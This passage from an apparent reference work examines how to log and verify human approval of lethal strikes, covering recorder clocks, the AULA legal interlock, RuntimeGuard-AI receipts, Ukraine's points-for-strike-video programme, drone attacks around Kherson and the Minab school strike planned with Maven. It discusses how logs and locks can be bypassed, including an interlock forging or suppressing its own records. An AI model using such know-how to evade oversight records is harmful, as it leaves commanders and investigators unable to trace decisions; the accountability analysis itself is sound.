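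The order of the time stamps is only as reliable as the clocks. Suppose the drone fires by itself at 14:06:52 and the operator presses the button a second later. If the console's clock is two seconds slow, it stamps the command 14:06:51, and the sequence looks correct. A slow clock can also make an honest crew's record look wrong. In the table of the invented strike, the munition left 0.4 seconds after the command, so if the drone's clock were one second slow, the shot would seem to have come first.

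To avoid both errors, the difference between the two clocks must be smaller than the time between command and shot. A clock whose rate is off by one part in a million drifts 2.6 seconds in 30 days, so setting it at each inspection would not be enough. Satellite signals could correct it between inspections, but an enemy can jam them.

Jamming can also keep the identifier from reaching the weapon. Altmann, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), explains that armed forces are attracted to autonomous weapons partly because the weapons don't need a permanent radio link, which an enemy can detect or disrupt and which slows the weapons' reactions. Identifiers will therefore go missing most often in the battles where a commander has the strongest reason to switch on an autonomous mode. The console could keep resending the identifier until the weapon confirmed receipt, and the treaty could make every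 missing identifier grounds for requesting the record. Some weapons will still crash or be shot down with their glass boxes on board, so a missing box will not prove anything.

Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a sketch of initial thinking. Eleven years later, Altmann still described it as a concept that needed development and testing. The tasks he lists include simulating the glass boxes and their communications, writing rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and working out how to include automatic defences against incoming missiles, which the treaty would exempt from the ban. He also wants researchers to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. Hardware tests would come later and would require states to cooperate.

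### Weapons that refuse to fire

The glass box only records a shot, so a weapon can still fire with its recorder disconnected. The alternative is a lock that prevents the weapon from firing until it receives valid authorisation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the precedent of permissive action links, the locks that states put on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. It also notes, of weapons that could fire only in defence, that other states would need ways to check that nobody was building replacements without the constraint. A state could evade a lock, just as it could a glass box, by keeping an unregistered fleet.

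Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a similar lock, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), for AI systems of all kinds, including military ones. A defence ministry would register each system and name the officer accountable for it. Planners would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as signed documents that pair each paragraph of the order with a rule a computer can apply. Before the system acted, a component called a legal interlock would check the proposed act against those rules, then allow it, deny it or refer it to a named officer. In a drone, a dedicated chip would enforce the decision.

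The interlock would record each act before letting it proceed, so an auditor could test whether the log was complete. For chosen types of attack, the rules could also require more than one officer to agree, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer would have a separately administered interlock holding one share of a digital credential, and the weapon could attack only after enough interlocks had allowed the act and contributed their shares. An intruder who took over one component therefore could not authorise force.

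However, the permission comes from each officer's interlock, which is software that applies rules the officer approved earlier. Blycha and colleagues want the commander's judgment to operate "at the speed of the system". Unless the rules refer every attack to the officers in person, the interlocks could give all the required permissions without anyone having seen the target. The log would then show who approved the rules, but not that anyone approved that strike.

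AULA raises the same difficulty when a drone loses its link. The drone would receive its rules before launch and apply them without contact until it reached limits on area, time or type of target. A recall order would take effect only once the drone received it. The drone could keep working through jamming, but if it were armed and chose its own targets while out of contact, it would be the kind of weapon that Gubrud and Altmann want to ban.

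AULA has not been put into practice as a control on weapons. Its worked example is a fictional mountain-rescue drone, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Researchers are using supercomputer simulations to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but neither the results nor measurements of the delay added by the interlock have been published. The design also lacks a full account of the attacks it must withstand. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this account must include the possibility that the interlock forges or suppresses its own records, which would invalidate the claim that the log is complete.

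*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for controlling robots, notes that a valid signature on an order does not show that the mission is safe or correctly written.

### Storing the decision before acting on it

A system can lose records even when no one has tampered with it. A computer often keeps new data briefly in temporary memory before writing them to permanent storage. If it sends the weapon the command to proceed and then loses power before the record is written, as can happen in a command post under fire, the attack goes ahead but its record is lost.

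Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and tested software that addresses this problem for ordinary AI services. The software, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks a request against a policy, writes down the decision and returns a signed receipt. In its strict modes, it returns the receipt only after the computer confirms that the record is in permanent storage. In a faster mode it doesn't wait, and the receipt states that the record might not survive a crash. Beshane measured the difference on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four parallel workers and requests of 2,048 bytes:

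| What the software does | Typical delay (median) | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without keeping a record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record but does not wait for storage | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Waits for permanent storage, then signs | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for storage made the system more than a hundred times slower. Extra workers did not help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The typical delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

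This delay is serious for a busy AI service but trivial for human approval of strikes, which takes at least seconds. The test records were much smaller than a strike video, but a recorder can write video at 5 megabits a second as it arrives, leaving only the last fraction of a second to store after the command. Getting a receipt from an outside body would take longer, especially over a satellite link, but it would also protect against the destruction of the computer that holds the only copy, which Beshane's test did not cover.

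RuntimeGuard-AI also numbers its records. If a write fails, the software stops accepting decisions instead of skipping a number, and when it restarts, it rejects a log that has a gap. It can later seal large batches in a signed Merkle tree, and sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. The numbering reveals if someone has removed a record from the middle of the log. It does not reveal if an action bypassed the software or if the owner restored an older copy of the whole log. An owner could also show different histories to different auditors unless the auditors compared what they received.

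The software receives the user's identity and the time from other programs and verifies neither, so it would securely store the wrong commander or the wrong time if those programs supplied them. Beshane acknowledges these limits, and built this version after finding that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce the published performance claims. The tests used a single simple policy on one computer and did not involve a weapon.

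*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a 2026 post about a proposed logging standard from the VeritasChain Standards Organization, takes a different approach to missing records. Every strike recommendation from a machine must have exactly one recorded human response, such as approval, rejection or referral to a higher commander. An auditor can then count the recommendations without one. This check would not catch an attack that began without a logged recommendation.

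The post includes sample code, which uses a simplified substitute for real digital signatures. When a commander authorises a strike, the code records that the commander reviewed the estimate of civilian harm unless another program specifies otherwise. A system built that way would produce a complete, correctly hashed log of reviews that might never have happened.

### Combining a lock with a stored receipt

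An armed drone could use both a lock and a stored receipt. The drone would send the console a new random number with its picture of the target. When the operator gives the release command, the console would add the number to the record, write the record to permanent storage and obtain a signed receipt for the record's hash. The drone's release circuit would fire only after it had checked the signature and the number and stored the receipt.

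This would remove the dependence on clocks, because the console could not have included the number before the drone sent it, and the drone could not have fired before the receipt came back. It would also prevent that drone from firing without a record, provided nobody had tampered with the release circuit. The impact would need a separate record, because the hash must exist before the shot. The scheme would not prevent a machine from pressing the button in place of a person.

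The main drawback would be military. If the link failed, the drone could not attack, and a faulty disk at the console could stop a crew from firing while its own side was under attack. Armed forces would probably insist on an emergency override. The drone would then have to record each use of the override and send that record as soon as the link returned. Inspectors would need to examine every use instead of a random sample.

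## Ukraine: video records of drone strikes on a mass scale

The Gubrud–Altmann scheme is still only a proposal, but Ukraine already collects very large numbers of drone strike videos to decide which units get equipment. Under a programme called the Army of Drones Bonus, or e-points, a drone unit that can prove a hit on film earns points, which it spends on more drones. The programme shows how much strike video an army can gather and check during a major war, even when many of its weapons are cheap and explode on their targets. It was not designed, however, to show that a human approved each strike.

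### From the camera to a confirmed hit

Many Ukrainian crews fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by live video until the drone hits the target and explodes. The crew receives the video during the flight and can save it on the ground. A surveillance drone may also film the result from above. A unit needs at least two videos to support each claim, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

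The remaining steps appear in a guide for soldiers, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*:

1. The unit uploads its videos and photographs to DELTA, a secure system that the armed forces also use to follow events on the battlefield.
2. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, verifies the claim.
3. The points appear in the unit's account on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of drones, jamming equipment and ground robots.
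4. An authorised member of the unit places an order, which passes to DOT-Chain Defence, a platform for deliveries and paperwork.
5. The goods arrive after ten days on average, and the supplier, the unit's commander and the state procurement agency sign for them.

These systems began working together in August 2025, and by the 25th units had ordered 22,000 items, according to *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. By September 2026 the total had passed 750,000 items, worth 51.9 billion hryvnias (about $1.2 billion), the news agency УНН reported in *Выплаты по программе «єБали» задерживаются*. About 95% of drone units had joined by spring 2026, according to figures from the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*.

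Ukraine keeps the full list of point values secret. Fedorov wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points, and The Washington Post reports that an enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman. A government page, Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, says that in September 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or injuring a soldier, and that a capture earns ten times as much as a kill. If all these values still apply, a prisoner is worth about 120 points. A tank may be worth 40, but that number comes from an illustration in Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*, not from an official list.

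The official counts of Russian soldiers hit have risen steeply:

| Period | Soldiers hit | Units counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 18,000 | All in the programme |
| March 2026 | Over 35,300 | All in the programme |
| October 2026 | Over 41,000, nearly 24,000 of them killed | All in the programme |
| November 2026 | 20,002 | Unmanned Systems Forces only |

October's total was the highest since the programme began and brought the count for 2026 to more than 320,000, according to Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників*. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, accounted for about two-fifths of it. Their own figures total 50,266 soldiers for the three months of autumn, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). In early December they set a daily record of 875, according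 to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026).

Soldiers are a minority of the targets. In March 2026, units hit more than 151,200 targets of all kinds, almost 4,900 a day, each with video confirmation. If every claim came with two 90-second videos at 5 megabits a second, the month's uploads would take up about 17 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. At an assumed ten minutes per claim, Brave1 would need about a hundred analysts working eight hours a day to check them. A lawyer judging the decision behind a strike would need far longer, but could work from a random sample.

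The programme also weakens the objection that recorders are too expensive for cheap weapons, because one recorder at the control station survives the attack and can serve hundreds of drones.

### Results without approvals

An invented strike earlier in this reference had eight fields in its record. Official descriptions of the Ukrainian programme cover them very unevenly:

| Field | What officials describe in public |
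|---|---|
| Operator | The unit, but no named person |
| Commander | Nothing |
| Sensor data as displayed | Video of the strike, in clips that the unit uploads |
| Machine recommendations | Nothing |
| Commands | Nothing |
| Times | No clock readings, though monthly totals require at least a date |
| Weapon release | No separate signal |
| Impact | Video and photographs |

In *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, Fedorov says the uploads show officials what the crews hit, how far from the front line, and with which type of drone. That is useful for working out which weapons are effective, but it is little help in establishing who decided to strike.

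DELTA may hold more than officials have described. A command post might watch the same video as the operator and give permission by radio or chat, and someone might save that exchange. The ministry's guide doesn't require units to do so. It requires a commander's signature for each delivery of drones but doesn't mention one for the strikes that earned them.

Adding an approval to the upload would be technically easy, but the commander would have to enter it, with a time stamp, before the strike. If the unit entered a name when it claimed its points, the record would show only whom the unit chose to name. Outsiders would also want an independent body to hold the hashes, because the same state currently makes the videos, verifies them and publishes the totals.

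### How points affect what crews film and upload

Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, described the programme's philosophy to The Washington Post as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." This reward gives crews a strong reason to film their successes and keep the footage. Crews under fire might easily neglect an order to keep records for lawyers, because it would offer them no such benefit.

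The same reward makes the archive one-sided. Crews earn nothing for a miss or for an attack that the operator broke off because a child appeared, so an archive of confirmed hits leaves out the aborted attacks that would suggest a commander exercises judgment. A crew that killed a farmer by mistake would have a strong reason to withhold the video. Crews also have no reason to upload the long surveillance that may have come before an attack, because the last seconds and the aftermath are enough to prove a hit.

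An auditor could look for missing strikes by comparing uploads with supplies. Suppose a unit received 1,000 drones over three months, has 300 left and has uploaded 400 strikes. The auditor should then ask what happened to the other 300 drones. Most probably missed, crashed or were jammed, but any drones used in strikes the crew wanted to hide would be among them. The delivery platform already holds part of the data, but equipment bought with points only supplements ordinary supplies, so the auditor would also need the records of ordinary supplies.

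False claims are another problem. Two units might claim the same soldier, or one unit might resubmit an old video. Matching hashes reveal identical files, but trimming one frame changes the hash, and two drones filming the same death produce different files. Analysts therefore have to compare the places, times and scenes in the videos. Requiring two videos makes a false claim harder, but the unit seeking the points supplies both.

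It is harder to tell how far the points change whom crews attack. Officials doubled the points for soldiers in September 2025, when the programme confirmed over 18,000 hits on them. The defence ministry says that October 2026's total was 1.6 times that of October 2025, which implies about 26,000 hits in October 2025, the month after the points doubled. Crews may have attacked more soldiers because of the points, or filmed and uploaded more of the hits they were already making. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled back their equipment and begun relying on small groups of infantry, which would also raise the count. The loss of leaves and other cover in autumn would raise it too.

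If a kill earned more points than a serious wound, a crew would have a reason to attack a soldier again after a first hit had left the soldier unable to fight, and therefore hors de combat. Outsiders cannot check whether kills earn more while the point values are secret. The high reward for captures gives crews a reason to spare wounded soldiers, but a crew with a single FPV drone may have nobody nearby who can take a prisoner.

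The rewards also depend on continued funding. In September 2026 the defence ministry acknowledged delays in paying manufacturers, partly because it planned to refinance the programme with European Union credit, though it said funding would last until the end of the year. If the equipment stopped arriving, units would have less reason to upload anything, so a duty to keep strike records would need to continue after the bonus scheme ended.

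### Russian drone footage and the attacks around Kherson

Investigators have used footage from Russian drones as evidence of crimes. In 2022, the UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine to investigate violations there. *They are hunting us* (2025), the commission's first detailed account of drone attacks, covers Kherson and 16 other places on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro River. From July 2024, Russian crews across the river chased pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances with small drones and dropped explosives on them. Telegram channels linked to the units posted hundreds of videos of the attacks, often with music and threats. One had more than 50,000 followers.

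The Commission examined more than 300 clips and worked out where 124 of them came from. To corroborate the clips, it then looked for the victims, interviewed 91 people from the area, and collected death certificates and medical reports. A 33-year-old man described how a drone followed him along a street in Kherson in January 2025 and stopped above the tree where he was hiding. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which caused five serious injuries to his leg. A Telegram channel had posted the video on 11 January. The video confirmed the drone attack he described, and his account made it possible to identify him as the victim.

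The clips were also evidence of what the operators knew. The Commission concluded that they could have come only from the drones' own cameras, so they show roughly what the crews saw. The people in them were visibly civilians, usually in daylight, and the crews attacked anyway. Some crews waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors. The footage from around Kherson was clear enough for the Commission to find that the crews had attacked civilians intentionally, which is a war crime. It also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. At Uruzgan, by contrast, the picture was so poor that the crew could have been honestly mistaken, and investigators needed its conversation to understand what it believed.

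By October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river and the nearby gulf. It had examined over 500 public videos, geolocated 247 of them, and identified individual operators, their units and their commanders. The units belonged to the "Dnepr" Group of Forces under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. According to local authorities, short-range drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 in the three affected regions since July 2024.

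The Commission reached these findings without a record of who approved any particular strike. It inferred an organised policy because the attacks were repeated and many units used the same methods. It had already noted in May that the authorities did not seem to have tried to stop the attacks. This reasoning works for a long campaign, but a prosecutor seeking to convict a commander for one strike would need evidence connecting that commander to it. Some of that evidence may exist, because in July 2025 Teplinsky briefed Russia's defence minister on a drone control system that allowed his forces to work to a single plan and "keep track of their usage". Russia did not answer any of the Commission's 35 written requests for access, information and meetings.

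Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas. The Commission could not settle those accusations either, because it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no replies from Russia. Ukraine's own archive, DELTA, might help. If investigators could search it for every strike near a given village on a given day, a matching video might confirm or refute an accusation. Finding no video would not clear the Ukrainian crews, because a unit that had hit a civilian might never have uploaded the recording.

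The Commission also held that posting videos of civilians being killed and injured is itself a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. The finding concerns publication, so armed forces can store the footage for investigators, but they would have to control who can watch and copy it.

### A soldier with his hands raised

In April 2026 a drone from the Spartan Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only when it had almost reached him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The drone's video then cuts out, and footage from a second drone shows his body. The brigade submitted both videos for points, according to The Washington Post, which could not verify them independently.

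The two videos may not be enough to decide whether the attack was lawful. Raised hands can express an intention to surrender, but Article 41 does not protect someone who tries to escape. A man running from a drone could be surrendering, fleeing or panicking. The operator may also have had almost no time to react. If the drone was flying at 20 metres a second and was 30 metres away when the man raised his hands, the operator had 1.5 seconds, minus the delay in the video link, to understand the gesture and steer away. A reviewer would need the original recording with its timestamps, the drone's speed and distance, and any earlier footage of the man.

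The analysts who confirm hits presumably saw the raised hands. The ministry's guide has no step for them to send such a video to a military lawyer. Adding one would take little extra work, since somebody already checks each claim. But it could make crews more selective about what they upload, so the military would also need the unedited recording, not just the clips a unit submits.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine in some circumstances. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered a position to a Ukrainian force made up entirely of drones and ground robots, but he did not say where or when.

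### Fog, jamming and lost video

On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before. Crews need visibility both to attack and to prove the result, and the figures don't show how much of the fall came from fewer hits and how much from hits that nobody could film. A legal duty to record should therefore allow for missing footage of the impact but still require a record of the approval, which doesn't depend on the weather.

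Jamming is a greater problem because the enemy chooses when and where to do it. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, and the picture breaks up or disappears. Even without a jammer, a drone that dives behind trees or a hill can lose its signal just before impact. A one-way drone destroys its own camera when it hits, and the UN Commission notes that video from such drones typically stops as they are about to strike. A clip that ends early is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

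Altmann proposes storing the data from one-way drones at the control station, which solves part of this problem. The station can save every frame that arrived, including damaged ones, and log signal strength as evidence of jamming. Frames that never arrived are lost unless the drone's own memory survives, though a second drone may have filmed the scene. Drones that trail an optical fibre don't need a radio link for their video, so they avoid the problem as long as the fibre holds.

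### Machine guidance in the last seconds

Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to let software finish the attack. In a typical arrangement, the operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it by comparing each new picture with the last. The drone can complete the attack even if its link to the operator has failed.

The station can record the approval in this case, because the operator marks the target while the video still works. The record should include the exact picture, the mark on it and the time. There may be no record of what happens afterwards. If a drone covers the last 400 metres at 20 metres a second, the software is in control for 20 seconds. In that time, the software could switch to a second soldier who crosses the picture, or the targeted soldier could drop his rifle and raise his hands. With the link down, the operator could not see this or stop the drone.

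Encryption and delayed upload do not help with these 20 seconds. Film from another drone or a memory chip that survived the explosion would help, but neither is certain to be available. Where the software takes over early, a station record can prove that a human chose a target, but not that the drone hit it. Limiting how long the software may fly the drone after losing contact would reduce that gap more reliably than a better recorder.

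### Captured equipment and revealing footage

An enemy who overruns a control station could see weeks of strike video and the codes of the people who approved the attacks. The station can largely prevent this by encrypting each finished record with a public key, while the secret key needed to decrypt it stays at a headquarters far from the front. The enemy might still read whatever the station had not yet encrypted, and if the unit had sent no copies to the rear, its own side would lose the records too.

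A captured station also contains the key it uses to sign its records. The enemy could use this key to sign forgeries, such as a false order to attack a hospital. The armed force should revoke the key as soon as it learns of the loss. Records whose hashes an outside body had timestamped before the capture would remain credible, but investigators would have to treat later ones with suspicion.

Footage can reveal a lot even when nobody captures any equipment. In its first inquiry, the UN Commission worked out where about two-fifths of the Kherson clips it examined were filmed, and it recognised drones made by the Chinese company DJI partly from the on-screen readings. Enemy analysts could apply the same methods to Ukrainian footage and might learn where a crew launches its drones, which routes they fly and how close they come before the signal fails.

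Delayed upload protects a crew's position if the crew moves before outsiders see the video. It protects methods less well, because knowledge of a flight pattern or a weakness in the radio link may remain useful to the enemy for months. Removing coordinates from the picture would protect the crew but also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If the station hashes the plain video separately from the coordinates and other readings, as a Merkle tree allows, the armed force can release one without the other.

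The points programme discourages delay, because a unit that uploads late also waits longer for its new drones. Outside checks could still be possible, because the unit could upload to DELTA at once while outsiders received only the hash, as in the Gubrud–Altmann scheme. DELTA would then hold a huge collection of recent strike footage, and one intrusion could expose far more than the loss of any control station. Encrypting each unit's records with a different key would limit the damage, though the analysts who verify the claims would still need access to the videos.

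## Minab, 2026: what a logged approval shows when AI helps choose targets

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, software helped US officers choose and rank targets, a much earlier stage than in Ukraine, where software sometimes steers a drone after an operator has marked the target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike was on a building rather than on people an operator had singled out on a screen. It matters for records of approval because people then disputed whether intelligence analysts, commanders or an AI-assisted targeting system called Maven had decided to attack a school.

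### The school and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis by the human rights group Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times. The attack came at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Iranian officials told Reuters (2026) and other media that two missiles had struck in quick succession. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school building and 12 other structures in the IRGC compound, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation.

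*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US assessment put the US at fault. On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission believed the US had aimed a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission was not partial to Tehran, since it also accused Iran of crimes against humanity (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

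| Source | Deaths at the school |
|---|---|
| Iranian officials, quoted by Reuters | 168 children |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 people |
| Bowman and colleagues | At least 165 civilians |
| Amnesty International | 156 people, over 120 of them children |
| UN mission, quoted by YAC News | At least 156 people, mostly children |

Even if the US aimed at the building, the person who approved the strike may not have known it was a school. Just Security, a legal forum, treats the consequences of relying on inaccurate intelligence as the central legal problem of the case. A commander who honestly took the building for a barracks did not intend to attack children, but under the ICRC's reading of Additional Protocol I, recklessness can be enough for a war crime. So it matters a great deal whether the commander had seen a warning that the information was out of date.

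### How an old entry stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency usually produce the targets for US air strikes. A former senior defence official described the process in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but the entry may then go unchecked until planners consider a strike. The planners use Maven, sometimes with help from Anthropic's language model Claude, to turn the database into lists they can sort by criteria such as distance or the probability of destroying the target.

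The entry for Minab seems to have been badly out of date. According to a CNN report summarised by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base on one site, and those from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. Pictures from December 2025 show many people apparently playing in the yard.

Democratic Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that, according to public reporting, an analyst had questioned the building's classification as early as 2019. Officials still kept revalidating it as a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators blamed this partly on computer systems that did not exchange data, so others missed the analyst's note.

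CNN's sources described a different failure. Two US target databases, MIDB and MARS, carried warnings that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other urgent threats. Many other entries were not updated, and some relied on ten-year-old intelligence. According to Common Dreams' account of the same report, senior officials approved the strikes despite receiving messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

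Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and both may be right. Commanders may have known that much of the list was old, while the one note about this building never reached them. They would then have had a reason to postpone many of the strikes but no particular reason to remove the school from the list. An audit trail should therefore record general warnings separately from objections to a specific target, and name everyone who received each one.

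### From a yellow box to an order

Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a user can go from an object on the screen to a strike:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
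| Detection | Finds a possible target in video or satellite images and draws a yellow box round it | Checks the label |
| Nomination | Shows the object beside other intelligence | Selects it as a target |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks the available means of attack | Compares time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one |
| Order | Offers the command in the same interface | Orders the strike |
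| Monitoring | Shows sensor data from the scene | Watches the effects |

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that in Iran, Maven also generated attack plans covering the direction of approach and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

AI probably did not flag the school as a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The IRGC compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts choose in advance and military lawyers can examine. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. But Albergotti's sources were describing normal practice and did not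 know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

The language model Claude cannot have been the first to propose the target. The analyst's objection shows that US intelligence had classified the building as military by 2019, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Claude could still have helped to put the building on the list for the first day, or to rank it above other targets. To find out, investigators would need each version of the list and the settings planners used to generate it.

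### What Maven may store

Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from people who built it, sold it or used it. In public demonstrations, the Pentagon has shown the steps from selecting a target to monitoring the result. Palantir says the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years, and an anonymous official says language models made targeting five times faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it cites no measurements of how often users approve the wrong target with and without the system.

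Citing unpublished Palantir documents, CSIS lists six basic capabilities of Maven: battlespace management, target management, planning, image recognition, disclosure to allies and generative AI. The list does not include an audit log, but it is not exhaustive, and software that lets a user order a strike almost certainly stores the order. CSIS does not discuss whether Maven also stores what was on the screen, how long the military keeps the data, or who may search them.

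The screen would be the hardest part to preserve. Palantir describes Maven's map as live and synchronised, and US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, was already feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. If the log stores only a link to the map, a reviewer who opens that link in April will see April's data. The system would have to store a copy of the display as it appeared at the moment of approval, or enough dated data to rebuild it.

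Maven should make an audit trail easier to keep in one respect, because a single platform removes some transfers between systems. Stanley said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and at Uruzgan the analysts' doubts were lost between a text chat and a radio. But Maven can show an approver only the data that reach it. If the 2019 note was in a system not connected to Maven, even a perfect Maven log would not contain it.

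### What an approval entry would prove

Suppose Maven held this invented entry: "28 February, 06:40, target 0417, strike approved, officer K-22". Suppose also that it was signed with K-22's key and that an outside body received its hash immediately. The entry would prove that someone with K-22's key approved the strike by 06:40 and that nobody had changed the entry since. That would refute a claim that the software had acted without any human command, but it would provide almost no information about the decision.

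Janssen (2026) gives a general explanation for such cases in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. A yes-or-no question of fact about a particular event can be answered from a record only if some procedure can derive the correct answer from the record's contents. No procedure can do this if two different histories would leave exactly the same record but the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

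The entry for K-22 fails this test because the log would show the same line whether K-22 opened the pictures from December 2025, noticed the yard and asked an analyst about it, or selected fifty targets and approved them together. The hash would match in both cases.

Janssen argues that a record needs two features to support a legal finding. The first is "typing", which links a recorded event to a legal category. A log that identifies the target only as "0417" does not show whether the building was a school or a barracks. The second is the relation on which the finding depends. To find that K-22 ignored a warning, a reviewer needs to know that the warning concerned this target and reached K-22 before 06:40. Separate lists of warnings and approvals would not show this.

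One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene. To establish this, the log must show that a particular person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. With a cruise missile, that time may continue after launch. A Tomahawk flying 500 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour is in the air for about 34 minutes, and newer versions can receive new instructions on the way. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone with a working link could still have diverted it, and whether any new information arrived during the flight.

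Janssen presents typing and relations as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have both and still be incomplete or false. The argument excludes questions that call for an evaluation, so it cannot settle whether a commander did "everything feasible" to verify a target, although it applies to many of the facts behind that judgment. Its worked legal example is the EU's AI Act, not warfare. Janssen has no results yet but plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first will get bare logs, the second will get logs that also show where information came from, and the third will get the full typed record. If the first panel resolves the questions as well as the third, the criterion is wrong or trivial.

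For the Minab strike, these data would tell a reviewer more than the approval itself:

| Data | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| The display, with the date of each image | Whether the approver saw the site as it was in 2013 or in December 2025 |
| The age of the intelligence and the date of the last review | Whether the entry was overdue for checking |
| Warnings, their recipients and the responses | Whether the approver personally dismissed a warning |
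| Earlier objections | Whether the people who revalidated the target could see the analyst's concern |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether the approver opened the images at all |
| Rejections and postponements | Whether approvers ever refused a target, and why |
| List settings, machine rankings and software versions | Whether software moved the building up the list |

Warnings are useful evidence only if they are selective. If a thousand entries all carry the same notice about old data, staff will get used to dismissing it, and the log will record the same dismissal every time. Dismissing a warning that a school's website lists the target's address would be much harder to justify later.

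If Kaine's account is right, officials confirmed the school as a lawful target more than once, which is a problem for anyone who treats human approval as a safeguard in itself. A tamper-evident log would then have contained a series of properly recorded but mistaken approvals. Further signatures add little if everyone who signs relies on the same outdated information, and they may even reassure the next person.

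### A minute and a half per target

The US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. A day has 1,440 minutes. If one person had approved exactly 1,000 targets in that day without a break, each would have received an average of 1.44 minutes, or about 86 seconds. The real number of approvers is not public, and the average changes a great deal with the assumptions:

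| Assumptions, for 1,000 targets | Average time |
|---|---|
| One approver working for 24 hours | 1.44 minutes per target |
| Ten approvers working in parallel for 24 hours | 14.4 minutes per target |
| Ten in parallel, with the review spread over 48 hours | 28.8 minutes per target |
| Ten in parallel for 24 hours, if each target contained 13 buildings | 1.1 minutes per building |

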